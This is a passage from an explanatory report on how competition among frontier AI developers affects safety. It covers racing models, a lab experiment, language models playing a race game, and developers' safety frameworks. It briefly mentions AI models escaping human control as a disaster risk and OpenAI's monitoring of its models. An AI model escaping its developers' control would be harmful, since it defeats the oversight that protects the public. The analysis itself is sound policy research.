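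This doesn't necessarily conflict with the stag hunt, in which information can persuade companies to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues consider information about how capable a rival is, while companies in the stag hunt need to know whether a rival is being careful. An inspector could in principle report that a company had done its safety tests without revealing how good its models were, but the two are hard to separate in practice. METR's review of Anthropic partly assessed safety claims, but it also showed rivals how fast Anthropic was improving. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can damage the trust that teams need to reach agreements.

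The model is also very simple. In it, teams choose their level of safety only once, a disaster hurts everyone equally, and each increase in safety slows a team down by the same amount.

### How risky behaviour spreads

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model calculate their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that companies tend to copy whoever is doing well. In its model, pairs of companies race through development steps towards a large prize, earning a little money along the way. A safe company pays for its precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe company pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, v, but has a probability r of a disaster in which it loses everything.

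Some companies are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others start safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous step.

If the race is short, the prize matters much more than the money earned along the way. The payoffs per unit of time are then roughly as follows, scaled so that a safe company competing against another safe company gets 1.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
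|---|---|---|
| Safe company gets | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe company gets | 2v(1 − r) | v(1 − r) |

An unsafe company wins the whole prize against a safe rival but shares it with an unsafe one. It reaches the prize v times as fast as a safe company and keeps its winnings with probability 1 − r.

Two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones if 1 > v(1 − r), which means r > 1 − 1/v. But safe behaviour needs more than that to spread. It has to be the better choice for a company that is equally likely to meet a safe rival or an unsafe one:

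1 + 0 > 2v(1 − r) + v(1 − r), or r > 1 − 1/(3v)

If cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, the companies would all be better off if they were all safe, but they end up unsafe because they copy each other.

With the same payoffs, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 67%. Above 67%, the game becomes a stag hunt, because a company prefers to be safe if its rival is safe. Yet unsafe behaviour keeps spreading until the risk reaches 78%, because a company does so badly when it is the only safe one. So even companies that are willing to slow down together may not do so by watching and copying each other.

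Han and colleagues argue that regulation would do harm when the risk is below the lower threshold, since the companies do better by moving fast. But they measure social welfare by the companies' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public. The argument is therefore weak for a technology that could hurt people with no stake in the race.

In a long race, the money earned at each step matters more than the distant prize. Han and colleagues assume that an unsafe company may be caught at any step and earn nothing from its product for that step. The threat of losing this income, together with the risk of disaster, leads most companies in a long race to act safely. They may even be more cautious than is good for them, because disaster is unlikely. In a short race, losing a step's income hardly matters to a company that is about to win the prize.

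A developer's behaviour may therefore depend on how soon it expects the race to end. If it expects recursive self-improvement within two years, it has little reason to worry about next year's sales, but if it shares Ege Erdil's median estimate of 2040 for full automation, it needs customers to keep trusting it for 14 years.

### When competition reduces spending on safety

Askell and colleagues argue that even a company certain to be first would spend money on safety, because dangerous products drive away customers and can lead to lawsuits or stricter rules. They then ask when competition would make it spend less.

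For competition to become a race at the expense of safety, the reward for coming first must be at least moderately larger than the reward for coming second. Companies must also be able to move money and people from safety to faster development, and safety work must cost more than it brings back in sales and avoided lawsuits. Finally, no leader can be so far ahead that it can ignore its rivals. Under these conditions, a company that cuts safety makes its rivals more likely to fall behind, so they have a reason to cut safety too. In the worst case, they keep cutting safety until winning is barely worth the risk.

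These conditions don't always hold. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies that enter a market later often do better than the first, because they can learn from its research and mistakes. Frontier developers' leads have been short, which makes arriving first less valuable. But customers tend to stay with a developer as long as it keeps up, so one that falls far behind risks losing them. Together these facts suggest that being early gives a moderate advantage, which is enough for the argument to hold.

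Companies have motives other than profit. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to examine a bad case, but they warn that assuming the worst about companies can make the companies behave worse.

Drug companies also gain a great deal by reaching the market early, yet they don't sell untested pills. Askell and colleagues argue that this is because regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These forces were weaker for AI in 2019, when Askell and colleagues wrote. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complicated model is, and there was little regulation aimed at AI. A company also can't pay in full for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so it has less reason to prevent one.

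### Does safety really slow companies down?

Safety work slows a developer less than Armstrong, Han, Askell and their colleagues all assume, or not at all, if customers pay enough extra for a safe product. Arbel and Tokson point out that people don't always choose the smartest model, because they also care about factors such as reliability and cost. Where mistakes are expensive, as in programming, customers will pay more for a model that fails less often. The developer can spend the extra revenue on more staff or chips, which make up for some of the time lost to testing.

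Armstrong and colleagues' model can be extended to include customers who value reliability. Suppose sales to these customers make up for half the speed that a team loses to safety work. The team's score becomes c − 0.5s. The runner-up now has to cut twice as much safety to overtake, so the leader can maintain a safety level of 2Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the same improvement as halving enmity. If sales made up for all the lost speed, the team would have no reason to cut safety.

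But customers mostly pay to protect themselves. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't lose its records. It gains much less from the model also refusing to help a stranger design a biological weapon, because the bank would bear only a tiny share of the harm. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. The drivers had good reason to want working brakes, but a failure could also have hurt pedestrians, who weren't Volkswagen's customers.

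Competition rewards safety only if customers can also tell how safe a product is. After using a coding model for a week, they can tell whether it makes mistakes, and a developer that sells a bad one will lose business. But ordinary use won't teach them about the risk of a rare catastrophe, and if the first failure is irreversible, it will be too late to switch to a safer supplier. So competition may well make AI models more reliable at everyday work while companies neglect the precautions that matter most in a disaster.

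## Whether closer rivals and open publication speed up the race

If developers can copy each other within months, coming first is worth less, which should slow the race. But copying also keeps rivals close together, which should speed the race up, because a small step forward matters more to a developer that is level with its rivals than to one that is years ahead.

A developer's gain from working faster is the prize multiplied by the increase in its chance of winning. If a lead earns $1 billion a month, a research push that raises the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $360 million when the lead lasts three years, but only $30 million when it lasts three months. Shortening the lead from three years to three months therefore slows the race unless the same push now raises the chance of winning by more than 12 points. An increase that large is possible when rivals are almost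 level and a few weeks decide who leads.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. It calls a race decisive when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. In the model, decisive races are usually more dangerous. States cut safety drastically when they discover they are close, and compete less when they discover they are far apart. Overall, the risk is lower when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive.

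### Why level companies try harder

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) argues that a company's reason to innovate is the difference between what it earns if it succeeds and what it earns if it doesn't. Competition can lower both amounts and still widen the difference.

Tougher competition pushes evenly matched companies to innovate and discourages those that have fallen behind. Suppose two evenly matched companies earn 40 each. If one moves ahead, it earns 70 and the other earns 10. Moving ahead and catching up are each worth 30. Now suppose customers become more willing to switch, so that evenly matched companies earn 10 each, a leader earns 60 and the company behind earns nothing. Profits are lower in every position, but moving ahead is now worth 50, while catching up is worth only 10.

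This leads to an inverted U, in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, attribute this shape to how long an industry spends in each state. When competition is weak, level companies have little reason to pull ahead, so they stay level for a long time, and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is fierce, one company soon pulls ahead, so the industry spends most of its time with a leader and a discouraged laggard, and more competition slows innovation.

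They tested this on 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994, grouped into 17 industries. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Patenting peaked near the middle of the range of competition. The curve had the same shape when they used privatisations, the European single market and interventions by competition authorities to isolate the effect of competition on innovation. The curve was steeper in industries where companies were technologically close. When they measured innovation by research spending, for which they had far less data, the shape was similar but not statistically significant.

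### How much copying is enough to slow the race

The 2005 model also includes copying. A company can be at most one step ahead, and a laggard can catch up by paying for research or, at a rate h, by copying for free. If moving ahead from a level position brings an extra profit g, each level company's rate of innovation is:

√(h² + 2g) − h

The rate rises with g. It falls with h because a lead is worth less when rivals soon copy it. But copying also lets laggards catch up, and the frontier advances only when companies that are level try to pull ahead. The table applies the model's formulas to an example in which level companies earn nothing and a leader earns 0.5.

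| Average time to copy a leader for free | Innovation rate of each level company | Share of time spent level | Advances at the frontier per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 17% | 0.34 |
| One period | 0.41 | 56% | 0.46 |
| One fifth of a period | 0.10 | 96% | 0.19 |

Some copying speeds up progress because it keeps bringing companies level with each other, and they then try to pull ahead again. Progress slows when there is a great deal of copying, because companies have little reason to pull ahead. Aghion and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2000 with a model that lets a company get more than one step ahead. In that model, a little imitation almost always raises growth, but growth falls to zero as imitation becomes effortless.

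The best closed developers look like the level companies in this model, because they are close enough to keep overtaking each other. The model therefore predicts that readier customers would make them race harder. They also seem nearer the middle row of the table than the bottom, since rivals need months to catch up and the leader earns good money in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic both lose money, which would put them far past the peak if profit margins were the only measure. But Anthropic, at least, loses money mainly because it spends so much on future models, not because rivals have forced its prices down.

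In the 2005 model, the leader never innovates, because a laggard would immediately copy its previous step. This poorly describes a developer that hopes recursive self-improvement will make its lead grow. For such a developer, g may stay large even if every lead so far has been short.

The theory in Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) predicts that competitors try harder as the gap between them closes, and that the leader tries harder than the follower. Laboratory experiments give these predictions mixed support. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), Kassab and Xie had pairs of people choose how much to invest in each round of a race. Tied players invested most, followed by leaders and then followers. Players also invested more after a round in which they had benefited from their rival's research. But in an earlier experiment by Zizzo, also called *Racing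 with uncertainty*, investment mostly didn't change with the gap in the way the theory predicted, and leaders didn't invest more than followers who were only slightly behind.

Companies that fall behind and become discouraged may be no safer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe steps more often. A company that sees no point in spending more on research may still risk skipping its tests.

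### A model of three developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), focuses on the danger of going too fast, which analyses of patents and profits leave out. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each developer divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. At full speed, 50% goes to capability research and 5% to safety, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so a developer that slows down has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage. Halving the share for capability research to 25% therefore lengthens the takeoff by only about four months.

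The hazard is the chance per month of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. Part of it comes from having a powerful AI model, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both parts, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. Delay allows more safety research but also adds months of exposure to dangerous AI models. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add to the danger, and no developer in the model would slow down.

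A disaster at one developer destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, each keeps a business worth B and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3B. A developer's payoff is:

chance of no disaster × discount for waiting × (B + 3B × chance of winning)

Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08. With three developers, one that arrives a year before both of its rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

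### Where the pressure to race comes from

Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard, added up over the takeoff, before a developer accepts it. A common rule that slows all three developers together doesn't change anyone's chance of winning the prize. They lose only from waiting, by 0.25% a month at the model's discount rate, so they should accept a month's delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25%, or 0.0025.

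A developer that delays alone bears the whole cost of waiting but makes only its own third of the industry safer. It therefore needs a reduction three times as large, 0.75%. It also loses ground in the contest, which costs it another 2.5% of its expected payoff, and again it needs three times as much in return:

3 × 0.25% + 3 × 2.5% = 8.25%

Of those 8.25 points, discounting accounts for 0.25, shared hazard for 0.50 and the contest for 7.5. So a racing developer turns down delays up to 33 times as valuable as the least valuable delay a common rule would accept.

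| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. But if developers already count all the hazard they create, removing the contest closes only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The contest's share depends on the order because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65% of the gap.

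The common rule would nearly halt capability research, and few companies or governments would accept a wait of almost six years. If the rule can delay the end by at most 12 months, its best result is a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of disaster.

### What the numbers depend on

These results describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan then assumed that racing developers would put half their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore can't show that the contest is strong, only that impatience and shared hazard are too weak to explain the racing if the danger is this great and developers still race this fast.

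The contest matters less when racing is less dangerous. If racing carries a 25% chance of disaster, a common rule lowers the chance to about 4%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. Below about 12%, impatience and shared hazard alone are enough to push developers past the assumed speed. A longer takeoff changes little. If takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed and racing is as dangerous as before, a common rule stretches it to 84 months and again leaves a 4% chance of disaster. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, reproduces the assumed behaviour.

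The model's results depend strongly on how much a head start is worth, which is how short leads affect them. If each month of head start is worth half as much, developers cut capability research to 8% of their computing power, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 49%. Shrinking the prize from half the industry's final value to a quarter has almost the same effect. If a head start is worth twice as much, developers use every chip that isn't reserved for safety, finish in under 15 months and face an 81% chance of disaster.

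So weak moats slow the race in Gan's model, provided they reduce what a head start earns. They would do so if customers could easily switch to a later, better AI model. But Gan's model leaves out sales during the takeoff. A developer that needs this year's revenue to pay for next year's chips may have to keep releasing AI models even if there is no final prize.

### More developers

Cheap AI may also let more companies compete at the frontier. With the prize fixed at 3B, a developer will delay a month only if that reduces the hazard by at least 5.0% when there are two developers, 8.3% when there are three and 10.6% when there are four. Two developers take about 28 months and face a 53% chance of disaster, while four take under 15 months and face an 81% chance. More rivals make each developer less willing to wait, because it has more companies to take the prize from and is responsible for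 a smaller part of the total hazard.

That last step assumes the industry is equally dangerous no matter how many developers it has. Gan also tries the more natural assumption that every developer adds its own danger. Individual developers may then slow down as their number grows beyond three, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what is at stake. Total risk still rises from one developer to five in every case Gan calculates.

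These comparisons assume the prize stays the same as rivals arrive, but the companies that make entry easier by copying may also make winning less valuable. If the prize halved to 1.5B, with Gan's other numbers unchanged and the industry's total danger fixed, four developers would demand a reduction of 7.1%. Five would demand 8.2%, still slightly less than three do with the full prize. Whether more developers make the race faster depends on whether the newcomers also reduce what the winner can charge.

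Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about crowded markets. In their model, companies divide their resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power and safety's share stays fixed, so the harm comes from faster research rather than cuts to safety. Getting similar results from two such different models makes the danger of crowding more credible, though both assume a large reward for being first.

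Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of companies, all of them keep racing even though each would expect to be worse off if it achieved AGI. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of bringing the winner a gain of 100 and a 60% chance of causing a disaster in which everyone loses 100. Winning is worth −20 on average, but if a rival will build AGI anyway, with the same danger, a company that quits expects −60. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), companies that will suffer from a disaster in any case "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

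Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the chance of catastrophe when there are more companies than the critical number and lowers it when there are fewer. UChicago Harris explains that when there are few companies, extra resources may let them spend more on safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power in a concentrated market could therefore make catastrophe more likely, even though it would delay AGI.

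### Publishing every finding

Open publication could remove the contest altogether. In Gan's ideal case, every developer publishes all its findings about capabilities immediately, so they all share one frontier and none can finish first. Each developer's research also brings the finish closer and raises the danger in the same proportion for all of them, so each makes the same trade-off between speed and danger as it would under a common rule. Average capability research falls to 0.06%, the same level as under that rule.

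In the model, sharing discoveries leaves developers with almost no private reason to hurry, which is an extreme version of the bottom row in the copying table above. The result is surprising because people usually expect sharing to speed up research, and it probably would if developers kept working as hard as before.

Real releases are far from this ideal. Gan notes that a developer that publishes late has a head start until it does. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to six months, and by Gan's figures a five-month head start would raise one developer's chance of winning against two otherwise equal rivals from 33% to 42%. Developers can also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. They can usually keep much of it private even after an open-weight release, because the downloaded model doesn't reveal how it was trained or what the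 developer will release next. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. Publishing only to domestic companies would require a way to keep everyone else from reading the results.

Developers would also have to agree to publish together, because one that shared everything while its rivals kept their secrets would give up its lead and get nothing in return. Full publication therefore needs much the same trust or enforcement as a common rule on speed. Gan considers the danger of AI escaping its developers' control, but not the harm that criminals could do with published methods. The developers in the model also never run out of money. Real developers that gave away every discovery might struggle to charge enough to pay for their chips. That would slow them down too, but it would cut their safety research along with the rest of their work.

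Partial openness could be worse than either full openness or full secrecy. If developers publish enough to keep their rivals close but withhold enough to gain an advantage by winning, the race stays close and still worth winning. The leader also loses time it might have spent on safety. A developer that needs six months to make a finished model safe can do that work and still release first if its nearest rival is a year behind, but not if that rival is one month behind and willing to skip the same work.

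## How people and companies act under competitive pressure

The models described so far assume that companies respond to a race fairly systematically. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested what people do by paying volunteers to play a simple AI race online. They published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Han also worked on the earlier model in which unsafe behaviour spreads as companies copy each other.

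### A race between strangers

Each player ran an imaginary company and faced one rival. In every round, both chose at the same time between a Safe move, which took them one step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them one and a half. An Unsafe move immediately earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a Safe move. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. When the race ended, the player in front won 100 points, or the two shared the prize if they were level.

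A winner who had made Unsafe moves could lose all their points. The chance of this rose with the share of their moves that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers kept what they had earned, no matter how often they had played Unsafe.

The table uses these rules to work out a player's average score over nine rounds if both players make the same move throughout.

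| Player's moves | Rival's moves | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

With a 10% maximum, always playing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. With the higher maximums, the choice between these two plans is a stag hunt. A player in the 60% group should choose Safe only if the rival is at least 68% likely to do the same, while in the 90% group a 3% chance is enough. People who had thought this through should have been far more careful in the 90% group.

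Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, meaning they wrote them down publicly before collecting the data. They predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the two groups played almost identically. They also predicted that people who took bigger gambles in a separate test would play Unsafe more often, but those people didn't.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first two groups behaved. Its members seem to have played Unsafe somewhat more often, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

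### Copying a rival and falling behind

The data supported neither prediction, so the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Exploratory analysis like this is more likely to find patterns that are due to chance.

The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. But in the preregistered type of regression, which accounts for some pairs being riskier overall than others, the estimate is less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some pairs may have started playing riskily early and continued, without either player reacting to each move.

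The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048) if the regression includes each player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.11) if it doesn't. In a simpler regression, the players who were ahead tended to be a little less safe. This is hard to interpret because choosing Unsafe is also how players get ahead.

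The game's rules may also explain some of the effect. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could play Unsafe for the extra points without risk. In reality, an AI developer that is behind its competitors can still cause an accident.

The experiment can't show that competition makes people take more risks, because every player had a rival and no comparison group played alone. The players also endangered only themselves, had no customers or regulators to answer to, and made about nine decisions each. The result is best read as modest support for the idea that risk-taking is contagious, because players tended to match a rival's behaviour and paid surprisingly little attention to how large the danger was. Executives may do the same, but they have more information, more time and much more to lose.

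### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game. Each model played against a copy of itself at all three levels of risk, which gave 60 individual records per model. The prompt contained the rules, the score so far and the rival's last move.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano chose it only 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

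People and models differed more in how much their strategies varied than in their averages. People's strategies varied enormously, while most models stuck to a narrow range. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. This is close to the strategy given in the table above for a player who expects its rival to reason in the same way. That is a good assumption for a model playing a copy of itself, but the human players had no such assurance.

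Pham and colleagues also told some models how their executive character felt about risk, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured risk tolerance had almost no connection with how they played. A model's choices in this game therefore depend heavily on a sentence or two in its instructions, which a company could write however it wanted.

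It also isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this thoroughly on only one model, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The stronger models may well have done better.

In races with three to five players, two OpenAI models showed no steady rise in Unsafe moves as the number of players increased. GPT-5-nano's share of Unsafe moves was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. This is poor evidence against the theory that crowding makes races more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs.

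### What developers promise if rivals are careless

Companies rarely explain their decisions as clearly as researchers can record them in a laboratory game, but some of their safety policies state in advance what the company may do if a rival is less careful.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust the level of safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

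Those conditions limit how far standards could fall, but companies could still lower their safeguards in response to one another. If safeguards could be scored and one company cut its score to 50, OpenAI could go from 90 to 51 and still be the more protective of the two. A third company with a similar clause could then also settle just above 50. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

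Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) treats rivals' safeguards as one factor in deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. If similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The passage doesn't require Google to announce when it relies on this reasoning or to keep stronger safeguards than the rival. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) had almost the same wording. The newer version is stricter in one respect, because it adds lower thresholds at which Google starts to manage some risks.

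The argument from marginal risk is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, because a criminal who can already get help from one unguarded model gains little from a second. The argument is much weaker for accidents. If two developers each run a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and the second developer can't excuse the risk it adds by pointing to the first. Google seems to recognise the difference. It doesn't list rivals' safeguards among the factors in deciding whether to deploy models that can speed up AI research, though it does let rivals' practice influence how tightly it guards those models' weights.

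Anthropic made the largest change. Its earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with a list of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

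The change to Anthropic's policy may be smaller than it looks. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers weren't making similar commitments. Still, a commitment that a company must publicly revise before breaking is stronger than no commitment.

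Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when it has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is about to get one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that their own model is safe. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. This is conditional restraint, meaning that a company slows down only if its rivals do the same.

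Neither promise covers the most worrying situation, a close race against a rival with poor safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover, but it doesn't commit to doing so. This gap has mattered more since November, when the company announced that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Because leads are measured in months, Anthropic may struggle to show that nobody else is close. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals are dangerous anyway, the risk report must be approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

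*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't keep. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Companies copy good practice as well. Anthropic (2026) claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own first policy in 2023, and that some companies later added filters like its own against biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, but the order of events fits its claim.

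### Less time to test

Two things could show competition squeezing safety work: shorter tests and faster releases. There is some evidence of both.

The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse, because automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took a team a week. OpenAI's framework relies on such tests, which the company can run on every important model, and adds slower expert studies where they seem necessary. Automation helps less when the test itself takes time, such as when people attempt laboratory work with a model's advice.

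Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models made biological weapons easier to produce. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In October 2024 the company had also lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. But several new models can come out in the six months before the next assessment.

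Model releases have become frequent. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis. If each model had needed its own two-month study, Google couldn't have finished one before the next model came out.

Google's four releases may not have involved four separate safety decisions. Developers often sell several versions of a model at different prices, and Google requires a new assessment of a later version only if it has meaningfully improved in ways that could undermine the earlier safety case. Google initially opened one of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to selected users, which a cautious company might do. It is hard to conclude much from the number of releases without knowing how different the models were and how long Google had tested each one.

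Safety work can also take enough resources to put a careful company at a disadvantage. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead. A rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing power for research or customers. OpenAI adopted the monitoring despite the overhead, and said in the same month that new safeguards were guiding the pace of its model development.

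### Was competition the cause?

Showing that competition caused a company's decision requires knowing what the company would have done without rivals. Nobody can observe that, and the decision usually has other possible explanations.

Anthropic's new policy is the strongest case, because the company blames competition. But it also gives three reasons that have little to do with rivals: its tests couldn't clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and some of the security it might need was beyond any single company. On security, it cites a report in which RAND calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would also have faced the testing and security problems.

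Arbel and Tokson warn that blaming rivals can also be a convenient excuse. But a company that had cut its tests to beat a rival would probably not announce it, so public statements could also understate the effect of competition.

Behaviour that looks like racing can have other causes. METR's evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and a company that makes progress twice as fast will probably release models more often even without pressure from rivals. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026 after the Hugging Face security incident and early signs that its Astra model might meet its most serious threshold for cyber capabilities. It had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before reaching that level, so the timing makes sense even if no rival influenced it.

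In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how well developers' safety measures work in practice, so it is hard to tell how much safety a company loses by cutting one. A convincing study would need dated records of planned and actual testing at several companies, to show whether tests got shorter just after a rival's launch. Developers hold those records and have little reason to publish them.

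The new policies could at least make some decisions easier to trace. OpenAI has promised to say so publicly if it lowers its safeguards because of a rival. If Anthropic cites the risk from other developers to justify going ahead, its risk report has to explain how its models and precautions compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. Anthropic may redact parts of the public version but must disclose that it did.

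## What one company achieves by slowing down alone

A company practises unilateral restraint when it slows down regardless of what its rivals do. In its current policy, Anthropic avoids promising this in a close race, on the grounds that the least careful developers would then set the pace. But restraint could make the company's own models less dangerous even if its rivals don't slow down, and rivals might follow its example.

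### How rivals respond

One estimate comes from Gan's model of three developers. Each puts half its computing power into capability research, and together they face a 75% chance of disaster. Gan holds one developer to a lower share and calculates how the other two would best respond. The last column of the table is calculated by putting the resulting speeds into the model's formula for the contest.

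| Careful developer's share for capability research | Each rival's share | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if all three adopt the lower share | Careful developer's chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

A developer that almost stops its capability research achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would, and gives up nearly all its chance of winning. Most of the reduction comes from the developer's own models. Its rivals slow down in response, but this accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points by which the chance of disaster falls. If they had carried on at full speed, that chance would have been about 61%.

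The rivals slow down a little because each now has a 49% chance of winning instead of 33%, and so has more to lose in a disaster. But a month's head start also adds more to a developer's chance of winning when that chance is close to 50%, which is a reason to hurry. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, slight restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the business each keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. Weak moats shrink the prize, so they could lead rivals to respond to restraint by speeding up, though from a slower starting pace.

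The rivals in this model respond only to their odds of winning and surviving. They don't lose staff or customers to the careful developer, and they don't learn from its safety research.

### The race to the top

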